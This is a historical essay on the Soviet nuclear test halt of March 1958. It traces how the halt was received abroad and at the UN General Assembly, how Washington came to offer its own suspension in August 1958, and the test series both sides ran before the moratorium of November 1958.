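Egypt and Syria had merged in February 1958 to form the United Arab Republic under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who was due in Moscow in late April. The visit is weak evidence that the halt had impressed him, because the CIA's bulletin of 1 April gives other reasons for it. Its analysts expected him to ask for economic concessions, such as payment in hard currency for Egyptian cotton, and thought he might also want to balance his recent action against pro-Soviet groups in Syria. He had put off the trip repeatedly over two years, and they doubted that he would choose to depend more on the Soviet bloc than he already did.

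These were guesses by American analysts, but they show why friendly relations with Moscow are poor evidence that the halt won a government over. A government that bought Soviet arms or sold cotton to the bloc had reasons to be friendly whatever it thought of the halt.

Yugoslavia's government was communist but stood outside the Soviet bloc, and the CIA noted that spring that it and Moscow were in an ideological dispute. The Yugoslav government still wanted an immediate end to tests, and friendship for Khrushchev is unlikely to have been the reason. Its delegate, Vidic, told the UN General Assembly in November that the matter was one of "the utmost urgency and priority". He asked the three powers to take account of the other members' views and reach an early agreement, whatever positions they had held in the debate.

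Indonesia, which had hosted the Bandung conference, showed its position at the United Nations that autumn, when it joined India, Yugoslavia and the United Arab Republic in proposing that all the powers testing nuclear weapons stop immediately.

### The African states at Accra

Two weeks after the Soviet announcement, eight independent African states met in Accra, Ghana, from 15 to 22 April. *Conferences of Independent African States* (2009) lists them as Ethiopia, Ghana, Liberia, Libya, Morocco, Sudan, Tunisia and the United Arab Republic.

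Ghana's prime minister, Kwame Nkrumah, opened the Conference of Independent African States with a speech printed in the conference's *General Report*. He said one of the conference's purposes was to appeal to the great powers to save the world from destruction. With a summit under discussion, he asked them to make "a supreme effort to resolve their differences", and in any case to "leave us to live our own lives".

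Nkrumah addressed this to all the great powers, without distinguishing the one that had stopped testing from the two that had not. His hope for a summit suited Moscow, but he gave much more attention to colonialism and racialism. He also warned that outsiders were using economic penetration and subversion to influence the foreign policies of "small and uncommitted countries". In their declaration, the delegates placed themselves "on the side of peace" and reaffirmed their loyalty to the United Nations Charter and the Bandung declaration (Conference of Independent African States, 1958).

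The Soviet Union had no African colonies, which gave it an advantage over Britain and France at such a meeting whatever it did about tests. Any goodwill Moscow enjoyed there is therefore hard to attribute to the halt.

### Western fears and American surveys

Several of the most confident claims that the halt won over Asia were Western predictions. In a 1 April estimate of Khrushchev's expectations, the CIA wrote that he "probably believes" his announcement would have far-reaching effects, and named Japan as one of three countries where they might be strongest. Two days later, a New Zealand editorial held at Papers Past predicted that the effects would be "immense", particularly among uncommitted nations and in Japan, Germany and Britain.

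In May, Denis Healey, a Labour member of the British Parliament, warned that people "all over the world" might take Britain's slow response to the Soviet initiative as evidence that it did not want an agreement, according to Hansard (1958). Dulles similarly feared losing Japan. They may have been right, but they were predicting what foreigners would conclude, and a government can act on such a fear without knowing whether it is accurate.

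The US Information Agency was better placed to find out. It wrote reports on foreign opinion for the president and other senior officials, and Orthmann's guide shows the kinds of evidence it collected.

Some reports measured the Soviet effort. One from January 1958 gave the weekly hours of Communist international broadcasting, and the July report counted Soviet commentaries by theme. Such figures can show that Moscow was talking more about disarmament, or more to India, but not whether listeners believed what they heard.

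Other reports collected comment from the foreign press. The agency could compile these surveys within days and see which arguments editors had taken up. But an editorial may reflect the views of an owner, a party or a government, and in countries where many people could not read, newspapers did not reach much of the population. An editor could also praise the halt while distrusting the Soviet Union, and a survey that sorted articles into favourable and unfavourable would easily have missed that distrust.

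Polls could have separated opinion of the tests from opinion of the Soviet Union. The agency worked with local polling organisations so that people would not shape their answers for Americans. It would have needed to ask similar groups the same separate questions about each subject before and after the halt, and to finish before American troops landed in Lebanon in July. The landing alone could have changed attitudes towards the United States, so the agency studied them both before and after it. Any fall in America's standing between March and the autumn might therefore have come from the landing and had little to do with the Hardtack tests.

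The agency also had some reason to find that foreigners thought poorly of the United States, since its job was to improve their opinion. Henry Loomis, its head of research, described its work as first diagnosing what foreigners thought of the country and then providing "treatment". This does not prove that the agency exaggerated its findings.

### The General Assembly votes of November 1958

The General Assembly's votes are firmer evidence, because governments had to choose between specific texts. But by the time they voted on 4 November, the Soviet Union had resumed testing and the United States had just suspended its own tests, so the votes cannot show what members thought of the March halt alone.

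UN members had spent three weeks arguing about disarmament in the First Committee, where every country had a seat. Four texts dealt mainly with nuclear tests.

| Text | Sponsors | What it asked for | Vote in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western draft | The United States, Britain and fifteen others | An early agreement to suspend tests under effective control, and no tests during the Geneva talks | Adopted, 49 to 9, with 22 abstentions |
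| Fourteen-power draft | India, Indonesia, Yugoslavia, the United Arab Republic and ten others | An immediate halt until the powers agreed on controls | Rejected, 41 to 27, with 13 abstentions |
| Compromise draft | Austria, Japan and Sweden | Success for the Geneva talks | Adopted, 55 to 9, with 12 abstentions |
| Soviet draft | The Soviet Union | An immediate and permanent end to tests | Withdrawn |

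The fourteen-power draft, the UN General Assembly's *The Discontinuance of Atomic and Hydrogen Weapons Tests* (1958), applied to every country that tested. It also called on all other states not to begin, which would have covered the coming French bomb. The sponsors argued that continued testing would encourage more countries to make nuclear weapons, and they cited that summer's report by scientific experts as evidence that controls on a test ban could work.

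Most of the argument was about the word "until", because a halt that lasted until the powers agreed on controls would continue without them if they never agreed. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 970th Meeting* (1958), the Venezuelan delegate warned that a country that gained from the halt could avoid an agreement for as long as it liked. The other side would then have to ask the Assembly for permission to test again, and he thought the moral pressure against doing so would be too great. Khrushchev had tried to put much the same pressure on Washington in March.

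Lall replied that if the talks failed, the powers could bring the matter back to the United Nations, which could call a special session. Members could discuss a deadlock there but could not end it. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, called an indefinite halt without agreed controls "totally impractical and highly dangerous". After the First Committee rejected the draft's main paragraph, the sponsors withdrew the draft. They reintroduced it in the full Assembly, where it failed again.

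The roll calls in the record of the UN General Assembly show how the countries in this section, and some others, divided.

| Countries | Western draft | Fourteen-power draft |
|---|---|---|
| India, Indonesia, United Arab Republic, Yugoslavia | Abstained | For |
| Ethiopia, Ghana, Libya, Morocco | Abstained | For |
| Sudan | For | For |
| Liberia, Tunisia | For | Abstained |
| Japan | Abstained | Abstained |
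| Laos, Pakistan, Philippines, Thailand | For | Against |
| Soviet Union and eight other members of its bloc | Against | For |

Only the Soviet bloc voted against the Western draft. All fourteen sponsors of the rival text, which called for an immediate halt, abstained, although several plainly thought the Western draft too weak. They voted with Moscow for the halt but would not join it in opposing the American proposal. Six of the eight states that had met in Accra supported the immediate halt, and none opposed it. Japan supported neither side's text and sponsored a third, which the Soviet bloc opposed because it did not call for an end to tests.

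Some delegates distinguished between wanting a halt and supporting Moscow. Nepal co-sponsored the fourteen-power draft, and its delegate, Shaha, said he had been unable to support the Soviet draft because it mentioned neither the Geneva conference nor an inspection system. Sudan's delegate, by contrast, told the First Committee that he would vote for the Western, Soviet and fourteen-power drafts.

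Valerian Zorin, now the Soviet delegate in New York, claimed that most Asian and African countries agreed with his government. The Soviet Union withdrew its own draft and voted for the fourteen-power draft, which he said contained the main points of the Soviet text. He was partly right, since both drafts called for an immediate halt. But the fourteen sponsors put much more emphasis on controls, so the vote showed Soviet support for their position at least as much as it showed their agreement with Moscow.

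The vote totals give little sign that the halt had won many converts. India's 1957 proposal for an immediate suspension received 24 votes in favour and 34 against, while the 1958 draft received 27 in favour and 41 against. Votes for an immediate halt thus rose by three and votes against by seven, though the two texts differed and the new Soviet tests may have reduced support for the later one.

Moscow did better over the membership of the Disarmament Commission, which it was still boycotting. India and Yugoslavia proposed that all 81 members of the United Nations should sit on it during 1959, much as Moscow had wanted, and the Assembly agreed by 75 to none, with three abstentions. Lodge accepted the change for one year as "frankly an experiment", and said he hoped the commission would not become "a mere megaphone for propaganda".

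## Did the Soviet halt push the United States to stop testing?

On 22 August 1958, less than five months after the Soviet halt, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year. The halt was one of his reasons, though an indirect one. He had responded to it by offering technical talks on inspection, and by August some of his officials felt committed by those talks. Dulles was also afraid of losing friendly governments in Tokyo, London and Bonn, and the president's scientists had concluded that the United States would gain by stopping after the Hardtack test series.

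### What the science advisers found

American scientific work on a test halt began before the Soviet announcement. The disarmament panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, the group of scientists under Killian, had asked what each side would lose if testing stopped and whether anyone could monitor a halt. The National Security Council took up the request on 6 January, according to the committee's list of its own actions (1959), and Hans Bethe's panel did the work.

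Killian (1958) sent the panel's findings to the Council on 28 March in *Transmittal of Report*. Bethe and his colleagues thought that a practical system could detect and identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small ones underground. It would need about 70 stations in those two countries, and mobile teams with immediate access to any place where they suspected a secret underground test. Aircraft would sometimes have to fly over Soviet or Chinese territory, because radioactive debris is the surest proof of an explosion above ground. With this system, the panel thought, Moscow could not much improve any but its smallest weapons through secret testing without a great risk of detection.

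The instruments the United States already had were much less capable. They monitored the Soviet Union and could miss a test of a few hundred kilotons, or possibly even a megaton, in some remote part of the world. Gromyko had told the Soviet deputies that modern instruments could easily detect any explosion, but the panel's findings supported him only if Moscow allowed the stations on Soviet territory.

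Killian stressed that the panel had left policy out of its report. The State Department's later *Summary of Print Volume III* of *Foreign Relations of the United States* states that the panel supported a suspension, but according to the President's Science Advisory Committee, the panel made no recommendation. The full committee made one two weeks later, when it met at an air force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. Its members concluded that an agreement to stop testing would keep the United States technically ahead for at least several years, "a position which could not otherwise be maintained". They wanted a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack.

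The committee had in effect adopted Bethe's argument that further tests by both sides would shrink the American lead. Eisenhower could accept that argument without trusting Khrushchev or worrying about fallout.

### The meeting of 26 April

Dulles took the question to four outside advisers on disarmament: Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense; John McCloy, a former high commissioner in Germany; General Alfred Gruenther, a former commander of NATO's forces; and General Walter Bedell Smith, a former head of the CIA. Strauss, Quarles and Killian also came to give their views. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958) enclosed a record of the discussion.

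Dulles began with the other disarmament measures and found an obstacle to nearly all of them. Strauss had suggested shutting down the plants that made material for bombs, but the British objected because they relied on theirs for electricity. Adenauer and the Pentagon disagreed with NATO's commander about inspection zones in Europe to guard against surprise attack. A plan to reserve outer space for peaceful uses had looked attractive, but Killian found that the Soviet Union was well ahead in ballistic missiles, so an early end to missile tests might leave only the Soviets with a working missile.

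That left nuclear tests, and Dulles asked whether the country wanted "further refinement of nuclear weapons" if it meant "moral isolation". He said that unless it acted soon to show that it favoured reducing arms, it might over the next few years "lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom". Their governments understood the American position, but he thought they were precarious at home.

Strauss called testing a false issue, because the danger to humanity lay in nuclear war. He also doubted that a halt would win much lasting goodwill, since even the gains from "Atoms for Peace" had soon faded. Quarles accepted that American warheads were better than Soviet ones but said the two countries needed different things from them. The Pentagon therefore opposed a halt unless the United States got something important in return.

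Killian answered that it was fair to question five more years of testing for marginal improvements and cleaner bombs. His committee also feared that Moscow might soon call for an end to missile tests, a worry that the events of March had probably strengthened. If Washington moved quickly on nuclear tests, Moscow would find it harder to link the two issues.

Lovett and McCloy were thinking mainly about the summit. Lovett expected a halt to do little for America's reputation, because the Russians would refuse adequate inspection and the world would then blame the United States for asking too much. McCloy feared a summit whose only result was a test halt. Moscow would not discuss Germany or Eastern Europe, and the West would in effect give up its position on both by signing such an agreement. Macmillan had already said he could foresee no other result from a summit.

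Both men therefore wanted Washington to announce its own readiness to stop, which would take "the steam out of the pressure" for a summit. McCloy preferred this to accepting a Soviet proposal. Dulles agreed that it would then be absurd for heads of government to meet just to discuss control posts.

Dulles suggested a halt of 12, 18 or 24 months, after which the United States would test again unless an effective inspection system was working. Gruenther pointed out that resuming tests would be hard once the country had stopped. Strauss predicted that Soviet negotiators would reduce the 70 stations to 50, then 25, then ten or fewer. McCloy thought even ten would be worth having, because Moscow would have accepted inspection.

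The speakers in the record referred to a Soviet proposal and Soviet propaganda, but none mentioned that the Soviet Union had already stopped testing. Dulles complained at length that foreigners saw America as militaristic. The halt had made that complaint more pressing, but he had been making it for some time.

### The case to Eisenhower

In a State Department memorandum of 30 April 1958, two days after the first Hardtack explosion, Dulles told Eisenhower that the "slight military gains" from more tests appeared smaller than the political losses. He also argued that a halt would serve existing policy. As long as the United States insisted on testing, he wrote, world opinion would not press Moscow to accept the American proposals on bomb production and aerial inspection. If Washington stopped insisting, it could "put the ball back in the Soviet court".

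He admitted that he might have made the discussion sound more definite than it was. He added that he did not know whether Strauss and Quarles "wholly agreed", though they had plainly disagreed.

Eisenhower did not decide at once. The State Department records that he wrote a note, probably on this memorandum, saying that he and Dulles were "to talk further" about the last paragraph, where Dulles had asked for authority to plan the announcement. On 2 May Dulles told him that they should meet to discuss a possible suspension when he returned from a trip, according to the *Record of Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Eisenhower asked how the bill to share nuclear information with allies was progressing.

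The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the opposite case on the same day as Dulles. Twining (1958), in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, listed what they still wanted to develop:

- small battlefield and anti-submarine weapons
- light warheads for use against aircraft
- warheads to destroy incoming missiles
- warheads for the next generation of long-range missiles
- a family of clean weapons

The Chiefs thought earlier studies had paid too much attention to whether America was ahead. They judged the American arsenal against the one they believed the country needed, rather than against the Soviet arsenal as the scientists had done. Even a very large lead over the Soviet Union would not satisfy them while the United States lacked weapons they considered necessary.

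Within the Atomic Energy Commission, resistance was beginning to soften. On 7 May its General Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, warned that the country was "approaching a crisis" over tests on their present scale. The committee thought most arguments against testing were exaggerated, but it wanted Eisenhower to promise a sharp cut in fallout before Hardtack ended. Under its plan, most later tests would be underground, and if Moscow agreed to do the same, the Western powers would limit open-air tests to one megaton of fission a year. That would have cut the fallout added each year to between 10 and 20 percent of the recent average.

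The committee would accept at most a two-year halt to above-ground tests, and unanimously believed that any tighter restriction would seriously endanger the country. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) records that Strauss gave Dulles the committee's report on 16 May and added that Washington might announce an end to tests that produced fallout. Strauss had opposed any halt to testing in March, so this was a real concession, though the laboratories would have kept most of their programme.

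### The technical talks

Eisenhower offered technical talks in his letter of 8 April, and Khrushchev accepted in May after a further exchange of letters. On 17 June Dulles approved the remaining Pacific tests and a set of underground tests in Nevada, probably for October. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958) of that date, Dulles did not want the plans to prevent a suspension after the Pacific series.

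By 10 July Eisenhower expected to need that freedom. He and Dulles had been discussing the growing foreign pressure to stop testing when he said, in Ottawa, that a political decision was probably coming soon. Joseph Greene (1958), in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, recorded that he was therefore inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to "tack on" to Hardtack any extra tests that it and the Pentagon really needed. The scientists in Geneva were still at work, so their findings cannot have led him to expect a decision.

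The Geneva meeting, which became known as the Conference of Experts, brought together scientists from both blocs in July and August. Burr and Montford name Ernest Lawrence as leader of the American delegation, but the science committee's list names James Fisk, a committee member, as chairman. The experts studied four main ways of detecting an explosion. Aircraft and ground stations can collect radioactive debris from the air. Other instruments detect the pressure wave in the atmosphere, the tremor in the ground and the electromagnetic pulse.

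The experts concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton. The posts would also detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The experts also discussed a denser network that could detect and identify explosions down to one kiloton, but it would need 650 posts, so a ban on smaller tests would mean accepting many more inspectors.

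Their report did not make clear who would work at the posts or how the control organisation would decide whether to inspect a suspicious site, and both gaps mattered a great deal later. The underground figure was also based on little evidence, because the United States had so far carried out only one fully underground test, of 1.7 kilotons. After more tests that autumn, American scientists decided that the experts had been too optimistic, though Burr and Montford consider that correction mistaken.

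The conference changed American policy even before it issued its report. Since 1957 the Western powers had insisted on linking a test halt to a cut-off in weapons production, but their scientists spent the summer in Geneva working out how to inspect a test halt on its own.

### The August decision

In the last week of July, Fisk and the American embassies in Moscow and London urged Washington to decide what it would do after the conference. According to the State Department, the Moscow embassy reported that the Soviets wanted an agreement.

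On 30 July John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss at the Atomic Energy Commission, handed Dulles a message from Willard Libby and Edward Teller. To avoid a complete halt, Libby and Teller proposed a lesser restriction. The United States and the Soviet Union could either limit fallout to one megaton of fission a year each or test only where no fallout would leave the site, which in practice meant underground.

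Dulles's disarmament assistant, Philip Farley, set out the objections to a limit on fallout in a paper that went to Killian with Herter's *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant*. He thought people would see the limit as a retreat from earlier Western proposals. He argued that it would not slow other countries that wanted the bomb or freeze the American lead, that it would be hard to enforce, and that it would let Moscow avoid inspection. Farley also expected the Soviet government to refuse the limit, after which it could go on using "its own unilateral suspension in world-wide propaganda". This is the most direct reference to the March halt in the American papers of that August, and it is one of six points in his list.

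Dulles brought the departments together shortly before 10 August. According to the *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he said he had at first liked the idea of limiting fallout but no longer thought it was enough. He argued that without "a radical step", America would go on as a militaristic nation "without friends and allies". He said Japan's government could not stand with it, and that India's government and those likely to come to power in Britain and West Germany would not. He thought this isolation was more dangerous than the threat of a massive atomic attack, as long as the United States could still retaliate.

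Quarles still believed that the United States would lose militarily by stopping its tests, but he no longer thought it had a free choice. By entering the Geneva talks, he said, Washington had "by implication" committed itself to suspend tests if the two sides could agree on inspection. Killian, who had also been tempted by the limit on fallout, said the Geneva discussions had changed his mind.

Quarles tried instead to narrow the halt. He wanted the parties to agree on inspection before it began. He also wanted to exempt explosions too small for the inspection system to detect reliably, because he assumed that "anything we cannot detect the Soviets will do". Dulles asked how anyone would prove that a small Soviet explosion had been just above the limit rather than just below it. Quarles conceded that somebody would have to adjudicate.

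McCone was the least persuaded. He said that the current tests were largely for defensive weapons and that the Polaris submarine missile still had only part of the explosive power its designers wanted. He feared that idle laboratories would lose their best people and that a halt would let Moscow catch up. He also denied that the Geneva talks had committed anyone, but he had not been in the government when they were arranged, whereas Quarles had been present for the arguments that spring.

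The Joint Chiefs objected again after 15 August. In a second *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (1958), they wrote that nothing recent had changed the military facts, which was probably true. They also warned that a suspension would in practice be permanent, because world opinion would make any escape clause useless even if the United States was satisfied that Moscow was cheating. The Chiefs now shared Dulles's view of how strong foreign opinion was, but they saw it as a reason not to suspend testing.

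### The offer of 22 August

Washington wanted to speak as soon as the experts signed their report on 21 August. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a White House discussion of the timing. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, thought they could risk waiting another week, but Moscow might use the time for its own propaganda campaign. Dulles had wanted to speak first in March for much the same reason.

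Herter also raised the possibility of a nine-month halt, but the United States would then seem to be stopping only until it was ready for its next test series, in the middle of 1959. Eisenhower had made a similar complaint about Moscow in April.

The British had still not replied. Macmillan had refused to give up tests unless America shared its results, and Congress had made such sharing possible in July. He still wanted an assurance about the information and asked Eisenhower to postpone the statement. According to the State Department's summary of his reply, Eisenhower said the statement was politically necessary. He also urged his own officials to share information generously. Macmillan agreed to the statement as well.

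On 22 August Eisenhower proposed that the three nuclear powers begin negotiating a test ban on 31 October. The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of the talks, provided the Soviet Union did not test in that time. It could then extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and the powers were making progress on other arms control. The terms had changed a good deal since the spring.

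| Version | Length of halt | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dulles, 30 April | Six months, then about a year, then open-ended | Inspection agreed, then installed, then progress on disarmament |
| State Department, early August | Three years | Progress on inspection within a year, and an agreed cut-off by the end |
| Quarles, early August | Two years | Inspection agreed first, and the smallest tests still allowed |
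| Eisenhower, 22 August | One year, renewable | No Soviet tests, then working inspection and progress on arms control |

Eisenhower offered a shorter halt than the State Department or Quarles had proposed that month, but he dropped the conditions that Quarles cared about most. The first year would begin without inspectors, and small tests would not be exempt. A year earlier, Stassen had called the cut-off "inseparable" from a halt, but Eisenhower included it only as part of the general progress he wanted to see later.

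The offer matched the Soviet halt in a limited sense, since the United States carried out Hardtack first and left itself ten more weeks before its own halt began. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between rivals, writes of "many hurried tests" in the seven months before the moratorium took hold. Nothing in these papers suggests that the Soviet halt prevented any American explosion in that time. It may have led to extra ones if the Atomic Energy Commission took up the suggestion Eisenhower made in Ottawa.

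After October the offer did limit testing. A year's pause ruled out the series planned for the middle of 1959, which could have gone ahead after a nine-month halt.

### Why Washington changed its mind

Dulles made his proposal on 24 March, a week before the Soviet halt, because he expected the Soviets to stop testing. He had opposed a similar plan in January, and the Bethe panel did not report until after his proposal had failed. The coming Soviet announcement explains his hurry better than anything else that changed for him between January and March.

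The *Summary of Print Volume III* dates the Soviet halt to 27 March and says the administration agreed that the halt required a "new and more flexible position". It cites a White House record that Goodpaster drafted on 28 March, before Moscow had announced anything. The record can therefore show only how officials reacted to a halt they expected.

Dulles returned to the idea in late April, when he could no longer pre-empt the Soviet announcement. By then he was arguing almost entirely from foreign opinion. That argument is hard to separate from the halt, because Hardtack looked worse abroad while the Soviets were not testing. But Japanese protests, Labour's campaign and Nehru's appeals all predated the halt and would have continued without it. Dulles was also predicting that friendly governments would fall or turn away, and none had yet done so.

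Macmillan's government was an obstacle for most of this period and gave Dulles a reason to wait, even though British voters were a reason for him to stop testing. The new law on sharing nuclear information therefore helps explain why the offer came in August and not in May.

The scientists' findings help explain why Eisenhower felt able to accept a halt, but they explain less about why he wanted one. He had been tempted by a moratorium since 1954, but the Atomic Energy Commission had always told him it was dangerous. Now he had expert advice on the other side. Killian did not claim that the science settled the question. On 6 August he wrote to Herter that the State Department's plan suited a government that wanted to ease tension or freeze Soviet progress. If Washington wanted to keep developing weapons while calming fears of fallout, it might prefer the commission's plan.

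McDonnell finds that rivals are more likely to cooperate when neither thinks relative gains matter. The American decision does not fit this finding well, since the committee in Puerto Rico recommended a halt because it would preserve the American lead.

In April, the wish to avoid a summit persuaded Lovett and McCloy to support an early announcement. It explains the August decision much less well. Neither Farley's paper nor the record of the August meeting gives it as a reason, and by then Washington had gone nearly four months without making the announcement the two men wanted.

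Without the Soviet halt, Bethe's panel would still have reported, Hardtack would have ended that summer, and the United Nations would have published its study of radiation and debated testing in the autumn. Eisenhower might well have offered a suspension by the end of the year. The technical talks seem less likely, because Eisenhower proposed them in his reply to Khrushchev's letter about the halt. Without them, Quarles could have gone on insisting on a cut-off. Somebody might have revived Selwyn Lloyd's 1957 suggestion of a similar study, but nobody had acted on it for a year.

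The American papers may also understate the Soviet influence. Farley warned the August meeting that if Washington delayed, any later change would "appear to be a result of Soviet pressure". Officials who worried about that appearance had some reason to give other grounds for their actions, even to each other.

Historians emphasize different factors. Burr and Montford write that the halt put Washington under "great political pressure", but in their account the experts' report made the American decision possible. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) follows the public argument over fallout. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives much of the credit to the international movement against nuclear weapons. In *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007), Benjamin Greene (not the Greene who took notes in Ottawa) stresses the change in who advised the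 president. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) focuses more on how scientists' contacts across the blocs affected Soviet policy.

The documents from April to August partly support both Wittner and Greene. Dulles argued from foreign opinion, as Wittner would expect, though he worried more about elections and alliances than about marchers. Killian's committee gave him the scientific advice he needed to answer Strauss, which he had lacked in 1954. But Quarles rejected Dulles's political case in April and never accepted that a halt was militarily safe, so neither public feeling nor scientific advice explains why he gave way in August. His stated reason was that the United States had gone to Geneva.

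## Did each side keep to its announced halt?

Strictly speaking, both sides kept to their announced halts. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September 1958, six months after declaring its halt, but the exit clause had allowed this since April, when the United States and Britain both tested. The United States stopped on 31 October, as Eisenhower had offered, and did not resume even though two Soviet explosions in the next few days released it from the offer. None of the three powers then tested for nearly three years, longer than any of them had promised.

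### The rush before 31 October

The August offer left the United States ten more weeks for testing, and the Atomic Energy Commission used them for a new series in Nevada, mostly of smaller devices. The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Slight at Geneva* (1958) reports 19 explosions by 30 October, when the commission stopped. That day people in Los Angeles learned that radiation there had briefly risen above the commission's safety standard.

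In one of the last Nevada tests, the commission exploded a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, deep underground. The commission said the explosion released no fallout, though stations as far away as Japan recorded the shock. *Time* pointed out that the Russians could now test underground too, and that the West would have only distant seismographs to detect it.

The total number of Western tests is harder to establish, because Washington had not announced every explosion in the Pacific. That autumn Soviet officials produced a list of 32 American explosions there between 28 April and 26 July, more than Washington had made public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban Talks* (1958), American officials admitted the list was accurate. Some suspected spies, because they knew of no instrument that could have detected the smaller explosions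 from so far away. Most observers thought Soviet submarines had been inside the test area.

Those 32 explosions and the 19 in Nevada bring the American total between the Soviet announcement and the Geneva talks to at least 51, not counting any in the Pacific after 26 July. The Soviet government put the total at "some fifty". It also accused Britain of increasing its tests, but gave no figure for them.

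The Soviet Union carried out 19 tests before the talks opened, all over Novaya Zemlya between 30 September and 25 October. They released about 12.9 megatons, nearly four times the yield of the winter series. The two largest, of 2.9 and 2.8 megatons, tested warheads for the R-7, the long-range missile that Soviet engineers had adapted to launch Sputnik. By Sakharov's estimate, the autumn series would eventually kill as many as 129,000 people.

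### Kurchatov's appeal to Khrushchev

In September Sakharov went to see Kurchatov at his cottage in Moscow, hoping to stop the new tests. He thought Kurchatov was the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev. A page of Sakharov's memoirs, reproduced in *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), lists the five things he proposed:

- no Soviet test within a year of the March announcement
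- changes to the devices awaiting tests, so that the armed forces could in principle use them untested
- an end to the rule that no weapon could enter service without a test
- more money for computers, so that calculation could replace some tests
- new ways to study how parts of a weapon work without exploding the whole of it

Kurchatov broadly agreed. He was in poor health, but said he would fly to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday, if his doctors allowed it. He went, but Khrushchev rejected the proposals. Sakharov heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and that he never trusted Kurchatov again.

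Sakharov was not at the meeting and admitted that he did not know the details. He also remembered the tests as coming "a couple of months later", but they began that same month. The main story is still plausible. Khrushchev was indeed resting when he received the Japanese professor Yasui on 13 September, and told Yasui that the Soviet press would announce the tests within a day or two. If Kurchatov arrived after that, he was asking Khrushchev to reverse a decision that foreigners already knew about.

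Sakharov's first proposal would have extended the halt to the end of March 1959, five months into the Geneva talks. It would also have required a much greater sacrifice by ruling out the autumn series, which Sakharov himself called a great success and technically important. Khrushchev resumed testing at about the point when continuing the halt would have meant giving up valuable tests.

### The argument from numbers

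Moscow's first justification for the new tests was the exit clause, which Khrushchev cited to Yasui. The other two powers had been testing since 28 April, so the Soviet Union had waited five months longer than its terms required.

Soviet officials then made an argument that was not in the March resolution. Gromyko said that Soviet security required as many explosions as the United States and Britain had together carried out "over the whole period of tests". Hanson Baldwin of the *New York Times* understood him to mean only the period since 31 March, and the Western total for that period had reached at least 43 by 9 October. But four days later, Zorin told the General Assembly that at least 100 more Soviet explosions would be necessary.

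The Soviet government settled on Baldwin's reading in a statement that its representative at the United Nations sent to the Secretary-General as the talks opened. In *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (Sobolev, 1958), the Soviet Union claimed a right to test "in a one-to-one ratio" with the other two powers combined, counting from 31 March. If they signed an agreement to end testing permanently, it would stop at once, even having conducted fewer tests than they had.

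This rule would have been of little use to a military planner, because what a country learns from its tests depends on what it tests. The rule was more useful in an argument with Washington, because it made the Soviet series look like a response to the Western ones and put pressure on the United States and Britain to accept a permanent ban.

In the same statement the Soviet government rejected Eisenhower's one-year suspension as "utterly unacceptable". It argued that the West needed exactly that long to study its results and prepare another series. The suspicion was reasonable, and Herter had privately worried in August that an even shorter halt would look that way. But by then critics were saying the same of the Soviet halt. The *Times of India* concluded that Moscow had timed it to fill the usual six months between test series.

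### The explosions of 1 and 3 November

When the Geneva talks opened on 31 October, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. For the next few days they were in the position the Soviet Union had been in over the summer, observing a halt while the other side tested. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, demanded an immediate and permanent end to tests, with talks about inspection to follow. On 1 and 3 November his government exploded two more bombs, each of about 10 kilotons, high above western Kazakhstan, using rockets launched from the Kapustin Yar missile range.

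American monitors needed two days to be sure that the first explosion was nuclear. According to the CIA, four stations detected its pressure wave, but at first nobody found an electromagnetic signal, and analysts could not quite rule out a meteorite. After the second explosion in the same area, and a search that found five weak signals from the first, they reported on 4 November that the first was definitely nuclear. They had also seen very strong signs of a test near the Caspian on 15 October, but later lists of Soviet tests show none there that day. American instruments could detect small Soviet explosions in the air, but they could probably also give false alarms.

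The timing embarrassed Moscow at the United Nations. The United States Mission to the United Nations (1958) told Washington that the General Assembly's First Committee finished voting on disarmament shortly after one in the morning on 1 November. One of the texts the committee approved asked the three powers not to test during the Geneva talks. The first explosion came about four hours later. The full Assembly did not adopt the text until 4 November, after both explosions, so the Soviet tests went against a committee's recommendation but not yet an Assembly resolution.

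In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said on 7 November that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation" under its offer. The United States would still continue its suspension "for the time being", and he understood that Britain would too. He would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop as well. He also said that the Americans had stopped before completing their own test series.

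Eisenhower might have claimed this freedom earlier, because his August offer had depended on the Soviet Union not testing, and Soviet tests had resumed on 30 September. But the United States had kept testing throughout October, so it would have had trouble complaining.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in August that once the United States stopped testing, world opinion would make any escape clause useless. Events soon supported this warning. The Soviet Union tested twice within a week of the American halt, and the United States continued the halt even though Soviet testing was supposed to end it.

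### A moratorium that nobody had agreed to

The explosion of 3 November was the last by any of the three powers for about two years and ten months. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium at the start of September 1961, two days after announcing that it would test again. It blamed the NATO powers, including France, which had exploded four bombs in the Sahara, according to Time.

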